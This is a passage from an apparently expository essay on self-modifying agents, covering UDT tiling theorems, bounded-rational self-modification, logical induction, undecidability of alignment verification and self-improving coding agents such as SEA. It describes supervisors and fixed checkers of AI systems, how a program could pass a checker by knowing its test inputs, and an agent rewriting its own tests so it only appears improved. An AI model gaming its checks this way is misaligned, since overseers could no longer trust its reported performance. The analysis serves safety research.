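| Clean in the morning | 10 | 6 |
| Pretend to solder | 7 | 5 |

The robot could also really solder a wire in the morning that forces it to patrol in the evening.

1. By fine-grained fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then patrolling, which is 7.
2. Replacing the pretence with the best morning action to go with patrolling can't lower the value. Here it raises it to 10.
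3. Choosing the best evening action as well can't lower it either. The best combination is still worth 10.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the robot can expect at least 10 from some ordinary morning action if it will later do "whatever belongs to the best combination". It doesn't need to know that this means patrolling.
5. By action coordination, that evening action is the one that will look best in the evening.
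6. The robot knows that it takes whichever action looks best, so it already expects to do this. Its best ordinary morning action is therefore worth at least 10, and soldering is worth only 7.

The last three steps remove a doubt that would otherwise lead the robot to modify itself. Suppose it could solder the wire and still finish all the cleaning. If it thought it was equally likely to patrol or sleep in the evening, cleaning alone would be worth 8, and cleaning and soldering the wire would be worth 10. Once it trusts its evening self, both options are worth 10, so it no longer needs the wire.

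But it has no reason to avoid the wire either. The theorem shows that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so it may be indifferent and could still modify itself into something else. In the terms used for the satisficer, this makes UDT reflectively consistent but doesn't make it reflectively stable. An appendix proves a closely related result from slightly different assumptions.

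Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. They describe the limits on self-modification as severe and hope to relax them, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The proof also requires the agent to have beliefs about its own beliefs, which are hard to define without contradiction.

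Faith in joint argmax also worries them. It is like a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before knowing what the move is. Vingean reflection was meant to let an agent trust a successor without predicting its actions. This assumption comes close to giving that up, because the agent must estimate the value of an unknown action as well as if it knew which action it was.

### An environment that ignores how the agent thinks

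The fairness assumptions in these proofs all require the environment to respond to the agent's policy and not to the thinking that produced it, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the agent's "ritual of cognition". For example, an environment can fairly punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Demski and colleagues think every proof of self-endorsement needs some assumption like this, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying the same.

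Policy fairness seems right, but it excludes more than spiteful environments. It also excludes any environment where one of two programs with the same policy is worth more because it reaches its answers sooner. Most of the earlier answers to the regress tried to account for that difference. The theorems assume policy fairness, so they don't address the most common reason for improving a planner.

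A critic of UDT has raised a different difficulty, which is that a UDT agent takes account of other agents whose choices are correlated with its own, but its earlier and later choices may be correlated with those of different agents. Suppose a future agent loses 1 unit of utility by cooperating, and ten similar agents are likely to do whatever it does. If the cooperation of each is worth 0.3, the future agent expects to gain 2 by cooperating. But if the present agent's choice of what to build isn't correlated with what those ten do, it expects only the loss of 1 and would rather build a successor that refuses. The causal reasoner had a similar problem, because it too wanted a successor that ignored correlations its present self couldn't use.

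In the critic's example, a person decides whether to program a machine to take some action, and a vastly more intelligent machine considers the same action a thousand years later. The person's decision probably correlates with those of other humans, and the machine's with those of other advanced machines.

Demski replied that every proof of self-endorsement needs assumptions, so it is more useful to ask when a decision theory tiles than whether it does. This counterexample would fail if forcing a later act always had the same correlations as performing it. Demski thinks the two differ only in how the agent thinks, and fairness already rules out environments that respond to that. The critic agreed that the assumption would probably defeat the counterexample, but wouldn't rely on it in practice.

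The critic seems to have the stronger argument when an agent expects to improve a great deal, because improvement changes the thinking that other agents might resemble. This doesn't refute the theorem, which explicitly assumes otherwise. Demski treats such assumptions as sanity checks. If UDT stops endorsing itself without them but still chooses a sensible successor, he would count that as a success, though he would prefer a more general theory that tiles under weaker assumptions.

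### Replacing foresight with learning

An unreviewed note from June 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, proposes weakening the assumption that resembles knowing the value of an unknown chess move. It lets the agent's expectation fall short by some amount ε. The remaining steps of the proof are equalities, so they don't enlarge this error, and a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. If the agent is also unsure about action coordination or its own procedure, the resulting errors add to ε.

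The note then argues that the average error tends to zero with experience, under several conditions on how well the agent tracks its rewards. The agent learns by repeatedly testing rules, each of which recommends a pair of actions and specifies the reward to expect.

A guarantee of low average error may be too weak for self-modification. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and zero in all the others. The average over the first 1,000 rounds is 0.004, but the agent may have preferred a rewrite in any of those four rounds, and one permanent rewrite is enough to do lasting damage.

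The main version also keeps the strong assumption that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. The note shows why this is needed. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and an alternative is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better by 0.1 whatever the agent does elsewhere. But if the agent expects to choose badly elsewhere when it takes the first action, and well when it takes the alternative, it will compare 0.2 with 0.8 and pick the alternative. The assumption is strong because the same procedure makes all of an agent's choices, so they are usually related.

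The note offers two ways to drop the assumption. The agent could settle for a bounded kind of optimality, checking that its chosen action is best whatever it chooses elsewhere, or it could accept an obligation to explore. Exploration seems ill suited to permanent changes, for the reason Demski and colleagues gave. If these arguments survive review, they would make the theorem more realistic for agents that can recover from their mistakes.

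### What an agent's approval of itself is worth

Suppose some planner does endorse itself under assumptions everyone accepts. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis asked what self-endorsement would show about an inductive method, a systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief. People want an accurate method, but they need some method to estimate which one is accurate. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank one another, so a reader has to know which one to read to find out which one to read.

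He calls a method immodest if it estimates that no rival is more accurate than itself. This is easy to achieve. In one of his examples, a fortune-teller uses her crystal ball to check whether crystal gazing is reliable, and the ball shows "Yes".

Lewis still thinks a method should be immodest. Someone who trusts a method that rates another one higher should switch to the other, so a person can keep trusting a method only if it is immodest. Immodesty is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and choosing among immodest methods requires other criteria.

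He tested how selective this requirement is on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. If *s*ᵢ of the *s* things in a sample belong to kind *i*, out of *k* possible kinds, the probability that the next thing belongs to kind *i* is

(*s*ᵢ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ)

The number λ measures caution. With two kinds and λ = 2, this is the (*S* + 1)/(*S* + *F* + 2) rule from the discussion of coherent but backward reasoners. With λ = 0, someone who draws a single red ball becomes certain that the next will be red.

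Using a standard measure of squared error, Lewis proved that exactly one of these methods is immodest for any given sample, so requiring immodesty determines which to use. But when everything in the sample is of the same kind, this requirement selects the method with λ = 0, which he considered extremely unreasonable. He kept the requirement and suggested changing the measure of accuracy or considering more methods.

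In his reply, *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), Stephen Spielman proposed that an estimate of accuracy should ignore possibilities that the evidence has already ruled out. He proved that this small change in how the methods score themselves makes every method in the family immodest on any evidence, where previously only one had been.

A single forecast shows how easily this happens. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance, and her penalty is the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. By her own beliefs, her forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21, which is lower than for any other forecast. Forecasts of 50 or 90 per cent, for example, both have 0.25. If it really rains on only 20 per cent of such days, her average penalty will be 0.41, while a forecast of 50 per cent would still average 0.25. Under this rule, anyone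 who reports her beliefs honestly will rate her own forecast best, however poor those beliefs are.

She can escape if she doesn't know what her rival will say. She might expect a weather service to be more accurate than she is because it has better data, and so decide, before seeing its forecast, to follow it. An agent's approval of itself therefore means more if the agent compared itself with rivals whose verdicts it couldn't work out in advance, and was willing to defer to them.

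Whole planners have the same problem as beliefs. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for an agent that can't modify itself, any policy is optimal under a utility function that assigns maximum utility to following it. UDT can also endorse bad planning if its prior is bad. Demski describes an agent that thinks it might live in a world ruled by lizards who reward agents for refusing counterfactual muggings. Suppose the agent gives that world a probability of one half, and the reward is worth $200. A policy of paying is worth half of $45, or $22.50, and a policy of refusing is worth half of $200, or $100. The agent therefore refuses, even after learning that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards. It won't want to rewrite itself either, because it would judge the rewrite by the same prior.

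Demski and colleagues want UDT to act on new evidence unless it has a good reason not to. In a variant of the mugging, the coin may be biased, and the agent sees some trial tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay only if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They don't yet know how to make an agent do the same with the results of its own calculations. This gap is serious because an agent that has hardly begun to think may have almost arbitrary beliefs about what its calculations will show.

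Failing the test of self-endorsement is usually more informative than passing it. Suppose 95 per cent of good planners and 90 per cent of bad ones endorse their own planning, and a planner is initially as likely to be good as bad. The chance that it is good rises only to about 51 per cent if it endorses its own planning, but falls to about 33 per cent if it doesn't.

An agent's failure to endorse its own procedure doesn't always show that the procedure is bad. If someone paid a large prize to every agent that abandoned its present procedure, even the best planner would recommend a change. A defender of causal decision theory might say that the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy similarly rewards an irrational disposition. Demski and colleagues would presumably answer that the problem is fair because the copy's behaviour depends on what the agent would do. The dispute over fairness therefore affects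 how much weight to give a failure, as well as whether the theorems apply.

Part of the dispute can be tested experimentally. Researchers could have programs choose whether to force a later act, have their successors choose whether to perform it, and measure whether both choices correlate with the same choices by other programs. Large differences between the two would support the critic of UDT. To test how well self-endorsement indicates good planning, researchers could have many different planners choose which planner in the group, themselves included, to hand over to, and run them all on the same tasks. None of the planners should set the scoring, and the group would have to include bad planners as well as good ones, because the result depends on how many of the bad ones choose themselves.

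## How much a limited agent can safely change in itself

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless for an agent that always finds the best option. A limited agent sometimes misses the best option, and it can make this mistake when choosing its successor. One response is to permanently prevent the agent from changing some part of itself, so that this part can check the rest. The opposing view is that an agent can earn trust in its later planning at every level, including the level that judges proposed changes. Demski's advice to adjust ceilings more readily than floors falls between these two views.

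### Small errors in choosing a successor

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) starts from the model that Everitt and colleagues used but drops the assumption that the agent is perfect. As in Hibbard's proof, the agent chooses both an action and the policy that will make the next choice, but here it picks the policy by name. Even in this generous model, the agent can't adopt every policy, because some have no name. A policy includes a choice of name for every possible history, and there are always more ways to make those choices than there are names.

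The agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ, so the most it can earn, counting from any step, is 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues compare four imperfections:

- An agent may optimise imperfectly, choosing options whose value is up to ε below the best.
- Its utility function may be wrong by up to ε at each step.
- Its probabilities for what it will observe next may be wrong by up to ε.
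- It may discount the future too heavily.

Only imperfect optimisation lets the losses compound. An agent with any of the other flaws still chooses perfectly by its own standard, so it never hands over to a successor that it rates as worse. Its goal or beliefs are still wrong later on, but it can lose no more than a similar agent that is unable to modify itself. For an imperfect optimiser, the most that the policy in force at step *t* can lose, counting from that step, is on average

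min(ε/γ^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.9, so the most an agent can earn is 10, and ε is 0.1, or 1 per cent of that.

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 and later | 10 |

An agent could lose everything after step 44 by choosing a series of successors that earn 1 unit at each of the first 44 steps and nothing afterwards. At step 1, everything after step 44 is worth only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. A plan that gives it up is therefore within 0.1 of the best plan, so the agent may choose it. An agent that couldn't modify itself would still be using its original procedure at step 45, and would again choose something within 0.1 of the best available.

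By comparison, a perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.005 at each step can lose at most 0.1, whether we count from step 1 or step 45. One whose probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 can lose about 1.65. That is much more than the imperfect optimiser can lose at the start, but it never grows.

The agent in the example has lost only 0.1 by its own discounted standard. The result should worry designers who added the discount to make planning manageable but care about step 45 as much as step 1. A milder discount postpones the problem. If γ is 0.99 and ε is still 1 per cent of the maximum, the agent can't lose everything until about step 460.

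This is a worst case, in which every error occurs where it does the most harm. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that all imperfect optimisers do this badly. Their model also leaves little room for self-modification to help. If the original policy is always within 0.1 of the best, no successor can improve on it by more than 0.1. A poor planner has more to gain, but its ε is also larger, and with an ε of 5 the possible loss reaches 10 by step 8.

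An agent that knew how error-prone it was might be more reluctant to change itself. Tětek and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that, in their model, the agent's thinking about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

### Learning to trust later estimates

The best case for earned trust comes from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a probability of 40 per cent is a price of 40 cents. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, a separate process supplies more proved theorems, and imaginary traders buy and sell shares. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a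 limited amount.

This requirement means that prices have to settle, because if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could make 20 cents on every swing. Similarly, if the inductor kept giving a 30 per cent chance to claims that some distant digit of π is a 7, traders would sell those shares until the price fell to about 10 cents, unless there were a quick way to work out the digits.

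*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the shorter version of the work, lists twelve properties that a good reasoner should have. One is self-trust, which means expecting one's later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than one's present ones. The inductor is designed only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties follow from those two.

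The inductor eventually assigns a probability of at least about 95 per cent to a sentence, on the condition that its later price for that sentence will be above 95 cents. If it instead valued the sentence at 80 cents on that condition, a trader could buy on the same condition today, sell later for at least 95 cents, and repeat this with other sentences.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of trust. A proof-based agent has to treat whatever it proves as certainly true, whereas the inductor only expects its confident estimates to be right about as often as their probabilities imply. It also knows its later probabilities only approximately. This helps with sentences like X, the statement that the agent gives X a probability below one-half. The inductor can avoid the contradiction by keeping its probability for X so close to one-half that it is unsure which side the probability is on.

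An agent could also avoid the Löbian obstacle by trusting itself for no reason, but it might then fall into the procrastination paradox and put off a task forever. *Embedded Agency* describes a successful theory of self-trust as a narrow path between these two failures. The inductor seems to avoid both, because traders would profit if it trusted its later estimates too much or too little.

A logical inductor trusts the same algorithm run for longer, whereas a self-modifying agent has to trust an algorithm that it has rewritten. Any fast prediction method can be a trader in the inductor's market, including one that judges other methods, so the market doesn't need another market above it. But the rule that sets the prices and the source of theorems never change.

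The inductor is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It wastes computation and has no way to direct it toward particular questions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes, so its predictions about itself could be wrong for a million days without contradicting any of the theorems.

Updateless agents have a different problem with limited resources. Demski and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that such agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves, but updateless reasoning requires the earlier self to compare many more options. With 10 possible actions and 20 possible observations, an agent that waits for its observation has 10 actions to compare, while one that chooses a whole policy in advance has 10²⁰ policies. *Embedded Agency* points out that this gives the larger problem to the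 less capable version of the agent.

### What no algorithm can decide

An agent that can't wait for its trust to build up might ask for a safety certificate before each change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm could provide such certificates in general. The preprint relies on Rice's theorem of 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

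Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its successor, and suppose a program's safety depends only on what it computes. The main theorem about self-modification has three premises:

- Some programs are safe and others are unsafe, and a program that never produces any output is unsafe.
- What the successor computes depends on what the present program computes, and not on how its code is written.
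- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and leaves the program with no output unsafe.

Under these premises, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its status, meaning that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. Whether Φ preserves a program's status depends only on what the program computes. The program with no output keeps its status and the safe program that becomes unsafe does not, so Rice's theorem applies.

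Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. This doesn't follow, as an example in the preprint shows. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change Φ removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The hard part is deciding whether the present program is safe. Once we know it is, we can immediately answer that its successor won't be, because the successor is never safe.

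Some other rules for self-modification do make it undecidable whether a safe program will stay safe after its next change. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and the rule Φ changes it so that it must finish its calculation for input 1 before answering input 0. A safe program then stays safe only if its calculation for input 1 eventually finishes, and no algorithm can decide this for every safe program. The theorem doesn't show that every disruptive rule has this effect.

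Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervisors can't solve the problem. A supervisor able to check everything a general system might do would have to be equally general, so its own future reliability would be just as hard to certify. Adding supervisors to check other supervisors leads to the same kind of regress as deciding how to decide, because the top one is always uncertified.

Checking a finite number of cases isn't enough either. If a checker tests only inputs 0 to 1,000, a program can behave well on all of them and badly on input 1,001. This example relies on knowing in advance which inputs the checker will test. If the checker instead tests 300 random inputs, it has about a 95 per cent chance of catching a program that misbehaves on 1 input in 100, but it would almost certainly miss one that misbehaves on 1 in a million.

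### An agent that picks its own changes

These results concern every possible program, but an agent only has to judge the changes it is considering. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, but it is easy to prove that a loop counting down from 100 will. Like a Gödel machine, an agent could reject every change without a proof, although it would miss some improvements.

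Gumbau Mezquita regards this as giving up some generality in how the system may change. That is fair, but the preprint also makes the stronger claim that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. But a system could keep changing indefinitely by replacing its planner every day with a different one that has its own safety proof. If each new planner also had to approve the next, the Löbian obstacle would return. The agent could avoid this by sending every proposal to one checker that no planner can alter, which is a good practical reason to keep something fixed.

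Careful selection helps less against the losses that Tětek and colleagues describe, because selection itself is unreliable in their model. The agent could adopt a rule to keep its present policy unless a change seems to gain more than 0.1. If its comparisons are never wrong by more than 0.1, the rule blocks the successors that earn nothing after step 44. But a change with a real early gain could still pass and bring the same distant loss. A later policy might also drop the rule unless something prevented that.

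### What has to stay still during a change

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, gives a more general argument for a fixed part. When one part of a system changes another, the part making the change must stay fixed, at least until the change is finished. Perrier calls this fixed part a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and asks what happens when a system can change its supplement too.

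The formal version uses three operations on the system's states. *U* updates the system, *D* applies the tests that tell its features apart, and *R* produces its description of itself. The expression

[*U*, *D*] = *UD* − *DU*

is zero when the order of updating and testing makes no difference. Perrier proves that if *R* is a combination of *D* and things that *U* leaves alone, then [*U*, *R*] is a sum of terms that all contain [*U*, *D*]. When an update changes the tests, it therefore usually disturbs the system's description of itself as well, unless the terms happen to cancel. Describing itself and then updating gives a different result from updating and then describing itself.

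Suppose a planner passes 90 of its 100 tests, revises its methods and then passes 95. If the tests are the same, it has improved by its old standard. If it has also rewritten the tests, it may be a better planner or it may have made the tests easier. To find out which, it needs something that stayed the same, such as a record of the old tests.

Perrier asks what makes the later system the same system, not whether it is safe or performs well. The theorem does not settle whether a system that changes its own tests can keep a stable identity. It only adds a condition that any unchanging mark of identity would have to meet, and Perrier expects most candidates to fail it.

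The argument doesn't show that any part has to stay fixed permanently. Two halves of a planner could take turns revising each other until neither contained any of its original code. While one half was being revised, the other would serve as its supplement. But if both halves made small errors of choice, taking turns wouldn't stop the losses from building up.

### Programs that test their changes

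The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tests whether its changes are improvements, whereas the original Gödel machine was supposed to prove it. Perrier writes that programs of this kind can change the policies they act on, but the benchmark tasks that score those policies stay fixed. Perrier also lists the Darwin Gödel Machine among systems that can alter their own tests. These descriptions seem compatible only if "tests" means those the program applies to itself, and not the benchmark. Testing is much easier than proof, but it gives no assurance about cases outside the benchmark.

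*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at JP Morgan Chase, describes SEA, a system that uses a language model to repair software. SEA can change a small adapter that steers the model and the harness, which is the software around the model. In the reported runs, the adapter adjusted how the system chose among a set of directives. SEA cannot change the language model itself or the controllers that decide whether to accept a change.

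A program that checks its results after every round, and accepts a change as soon as they look good, will accept many useless changes. If an ordinary test gives a false success 5 per cent of the time, 20 independent checks will give at least one false success 64 per cent of the time. SEA uses tests that remain valid however often it checks the results. Each test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds against the claim that a change is no improvement. If the claim is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

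Testing many changes also raises the risk of accepting at least one mistake. If each of 100 accepted changes had an independent 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 63 per cent. SEA therefore divides a fixed error budget among its changes. A budget of 5 per cent could allow 2.5 per cent for the first change, 1.25 per cent for the second and so on without running out, although SEA's own schedule shrinks more slowly. SEA takes this approach from the Statistical Gödel Machine (2025), which limits the chance of making any mistake because accepted changes are permanent. The budget does not limit how much damage a mistake would do.

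The statistical guarantees also assume that the learner doesn't influence the process that generates the evidence, but SEA's changes affect the data it is later judged on. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* leaves open whether the guarantees still hold in this case. It does cite a theorem showing that repeated retraining still settles down if each change shifts the data only slightly.

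SEA writes some of its own tests, which are intended to reproduce a software fault from its description. A fixed rule accepts a test only if the unrepaired software fails it. The accepted tests guide the search for a repair, while a separate set of hidden tests is used only to measure the final result. SEA can therefore extend its own standards of judgement, but only under a rule it can't change.

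The evaluation used 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. With GLM 5.2, the full system solved 28 problems, compared with 24 for a control in which SEA's additions did nothing. With a GPT model, it solved 34, compared with 29 for the control. Each result comes from a single run. If a quarter of the problems had an even chance of being solved on any run, two runs would typically differ by about 2.5 problems by chance, so the gains are encouraging but not conclusive.

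The choice of language model affected the results more than SEA's additions did. Freezing the model also limits what SEA can achieve, because its gates can only select among things the model already does. Most of the additions are search and checking methods that people designed, so the gains are weak evidence of what would happen over hundreds of self-modifications.

### What would settle the dispute

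Mathematicians could help by replacing the worst case in the bounded-rationality results with random errors. If 100 errors of 0.1 all point the same way, they add up to 10, but if they are independent and equally likely to help or harm, the total is typically about 1. An agent's errors probably don't all point the same way, but they probably aren't independent either, since the same flawed procedure produces them all. Another useful result would extend logical induction's self-trust to a reasoner that can rewrite the rule for setting its prices. This would show that an agent can earn trust at the level of that rule, which logical induction now leaves fixed.

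Researchers could also test the claim that a fixed part is necessary. They could run many copies of one program on the same tasks. Some copies could change only their tools and prompts, others could also change the procedure that proposes modifications, and others could change even the gate that accepts them. The researchers could then score every hundredth version on hidden tests. They should let each of those versions keep running for a long time, because a version can do well at first but produce successors that do badly.

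If the copies with an editable gate fell steadily further behind, that would be good evidence for keeping the gate fixed. If they kept up over thousands of changes, permanent protection would look less necessary. Even then, the experiment would show only that the program can do without a fixed part of its own while someone else evaluates it, because the hidden tests would have stayed fixed throughout.

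## Goals about plans instead of outcomes

Hidden tests score a program by what it does, not by how it decided to do it. The standard models of choice also leave out how the decision was made. An act's expected utility depends only on the outcomes it might lead to. Hibbard's agent ranks histories, which record its actions and observations. Two agents with the same history get the same utility, even if one thought carefully about every action and the other read them all from a table.

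Some goals don't fit these models. A person who likes crosswords wants to work out the answers herself, so copying them from the back of the book wouldn't satisfy her, even though it would fill in the same squares. A self-modifying agent could have a similar goal, such as planning better or having plans of a certain kind. We can write its utility as *U*(*h*, *m*), where *h* is the history and *m* records the agent's code and calculations.

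An agent might acquire a goal about its plans without anyone intending it. Kumar and Kokotajlo, whose maxim is to plan to plan better, recommend better planning only as a means. But they think agents quite often end up pursuing it for its own sake, because agents replace parts of their calculations with rules of thumb, and a rule that aims directly at better planning is useful in many environments.

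### Circular definitions of a good plan

Suppose an agent defines a good plan as one that leads to a good plan, and it has three plans to judge. Plan *a* leads to *b*, *b* leads back to *a*, and *c* leads to no further plan. For instance, *a* might be to collect data for a better search method, and *b* to search for better data.

The definition has two solutions. In one, no plan is good, so neither *a* nor *b* leads to a good plan. In the other, *a* and *b* are both good, and each leads to a good plan. To see that there are no others, let *F*(*S*) be the set of plans that lead to a member of *S*. A solution is a fixed point of *F*, meaning that *F*(*S*) = *S*. The empty set and {*a*, *b*} are fixed points, but {*a*} isn't, because the plan that leads to *a* is *b*. Since *c* leads to nothing, it can't be good in any solution.

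Definitions like this have a smallest and a largest solution, by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, as long as adding plans to *S* never removes any from *F*(*S*). With a finite list of plans, we can find the smallest by starting with no good plans and adding only those the definition requires. We can find the largest by starting with every plan and removing those that fail. Here the first method never adds anything, and the second removes *c* and stops.

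Kumar and Kokotajlo can reply that they measure "better" by a final goal, which lies outside the definition. This helps, but the agent also has to pick the right solution. Suppose *c* achieves the final goal, and a plan is good if it either achieves the goal or leads to a good plan. The smallest solution now contains only *c*. The largest contains all three plans, although an agent that alternates between *a* and *b* never achieves the goal.

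Measuring the distance to the goal, as they suggest, excludes the loop. Suppose *a* is five changes away from the goal and each plan must lead to one that is closer. Then *b* can be at most four away. But *b* leads back to *a*, so *a* can be at most three away, which contradicts the starting figure. A discount has a similar effect. If each plan is worth 0.9 times the plan it leads to, then *a* is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times itself, so it must be worth 0. Without the discount, *a* and *b* could have any value, as long as it was the same for both.

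The reply doesn't require the final goal to be about the outside world. The crossword lover could count solving a clue by her own reasoning as good in itself, and count other plans as good if they lead to that. The definition works as long as something is good for a reason other than the plans it leads to.

### Always one more improvement

An agent may never start pursuing its goal, even if that goal falls outside the definition. Suppose an agent can improve its planner for any number of rounds before it acts, and acting after *n* rounds gives a payoff of 1 − 1/(*n* + 1). The table shows this payoff and its value at the start if the agent discounts each round by a factor of 0.9.

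| Rounds of improvement | Payoff | Discounted payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.317 |

Without the discount, one more round is always better than acting now. An agent that compares only these two options will never act, so it gets 0. Choosing the number of rounds in advance doesn't solve the problem either, because there is no best number.

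*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar case, in which an agent can tap a reservoir now or maintain it for another step, and waiting always has a positive expected value. It also describes the St. Petersburg game, where the possible prizes grow so quickly that the expected winnings are infinite. After each game, a naive agent would give up its winnings and pay a fee to play again, because any actual prize is finite. A planner could similarly keep abandoning each new method to search for a better one.

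In the table, a satisficer that accepts any payoff of at least 0.95 acts after 19 rounds. A deadline can also get an agent to act. In the model of thinking and doing in *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021), an agent that hasn't finished always switches to doing shortly before the deadline, and an agent that stops thinking never goes back to it.

*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* offers a cruder remedy for what it calls the "procrastinator paradox". The agent assumes that if it doesn't do something now, such as washing the dishes, it never will. In the example above, the agent would compare the present payoff with 0, so it would act after one round and get only 0.5. This avoids the worst result, but the agent's assumption about its later self may well be false.

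Discounting avoids this false belief. With a discount factor of γ, another round is worthwhile only if

(1 − γ)(*n* + 1)² < 1

For γ = 0.9 this holds up to *n* = 2, so the agent does its third round and then acts. For γ = 0.99 the best number of rounds is 9 (10 is equally good), and for γ = 0.999 it is 31. The discount works because it makes the payoff for stopping very late approach the payoff for never stopping. Without it, the payoff approaches 1 as the agent stops later, so the agent always chooses to stop later, never stops, and gets 0.

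An agent may have good reason not to discount, though. One commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asked whether a wonderful human civilisation that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Someone who thinks it couldn't can't accept a utility function in which sufficiently late events hardly matter.

Caring more about the present can also cause procrastination. In Schwarz's *Rational procrastination*, a professor has to make an important phone call but has been playing a computer game all week. He values present pleasure more than future pleasure, and a few more hours' delay would do little harm, so he decides to play now and call later. Later he faces the same choice. More impatience makes him wait longer because the call is unpleasant, but it makes the agent in the table act sooner because that agent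 has to wait for its reward.

Kumar and Kokotajlo think endless self-improvement is mainly a problem in toy examples, since a realistic planner can improve itself and still watch for chances to achieve its goal. That seems right if the planner has a separate goal, but if better planning is the goal itself, endless improvement isn't a mistake by the agent's own standard.

### The procrastination paradox

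Agents that rely on proofs can postpone a task forever, even if waiting gains them nothing. In one example, each agent in an endless series can press a button or leave it to the next agent. They all want one of them to press it eventually, and each may leave it alone once it has proved that one of them will. The first agent might reason as follows.

1. The next agent will leave the button alone only if it has proved that a later agent will press it.
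2. Whatever the next agent proves is true.
3. So the next agent or a later one will press the button.
4. Somebody will therefore press it whatever the first agent does, so the first agent may leave it alone.

Every agent can reason in the same way, so nobody presses the button.

Step 2 is the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out when an agent's successor uses the same formal system. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that simple approaches in one formal model run into either the Löbian obstacle or this paradox.

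The agents could try to avoid Löb's theorem by using a different system at each step. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of theories that all include ordinary arithmetic, each of which proves that the next is sound. By the theorem, these theories have only nonstandard models, meaning that whatever satisfies their axioms must contain extra "numbers" that nobody could reach by counting. An agent with such a theory can consistently believe that somebody will eventually press the button, because the "time" of the press could be one of these extra numbers. Weaver's constants κ₁, κ₂ and so on, which also count down forever, seem to allow the same mistake.

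The paradox doesn't depend on formal proofs. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces it with agents that consult a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that reports the chances of what programs will do. Let *A*ᵢ mean that agent *i* presses the button, and let *B*ᵢ mean that agent *i* or a later agent presses it. There are two conditions:

- *B*ᵢ is true exactly when *A*ᵢ or *B*ᵢ₊₁ is true.
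- Agent *i* must press the button if the probability of *B*ᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and otherwise it may do anything.

The oracle can give every *B*ᵢ a probability of 1 even though nobody ever presses the button. Each *B*ᵢ then counts as true because the next one does, just as plans *a* and *b* were good because each led to the other. The oracle can't correctly report that nobody will press the button, because the agents would then have to press it.

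One reader found the mistake in step 4. The argument shows that each agent can pass the task to the next, but not that the passing ever ends. It would end in a finite universe, or if the first agent picked a positive whole number and each successor had to pick a smaller one. But this limits the number of handovers, as the series of weaker and weaker formal systems did.

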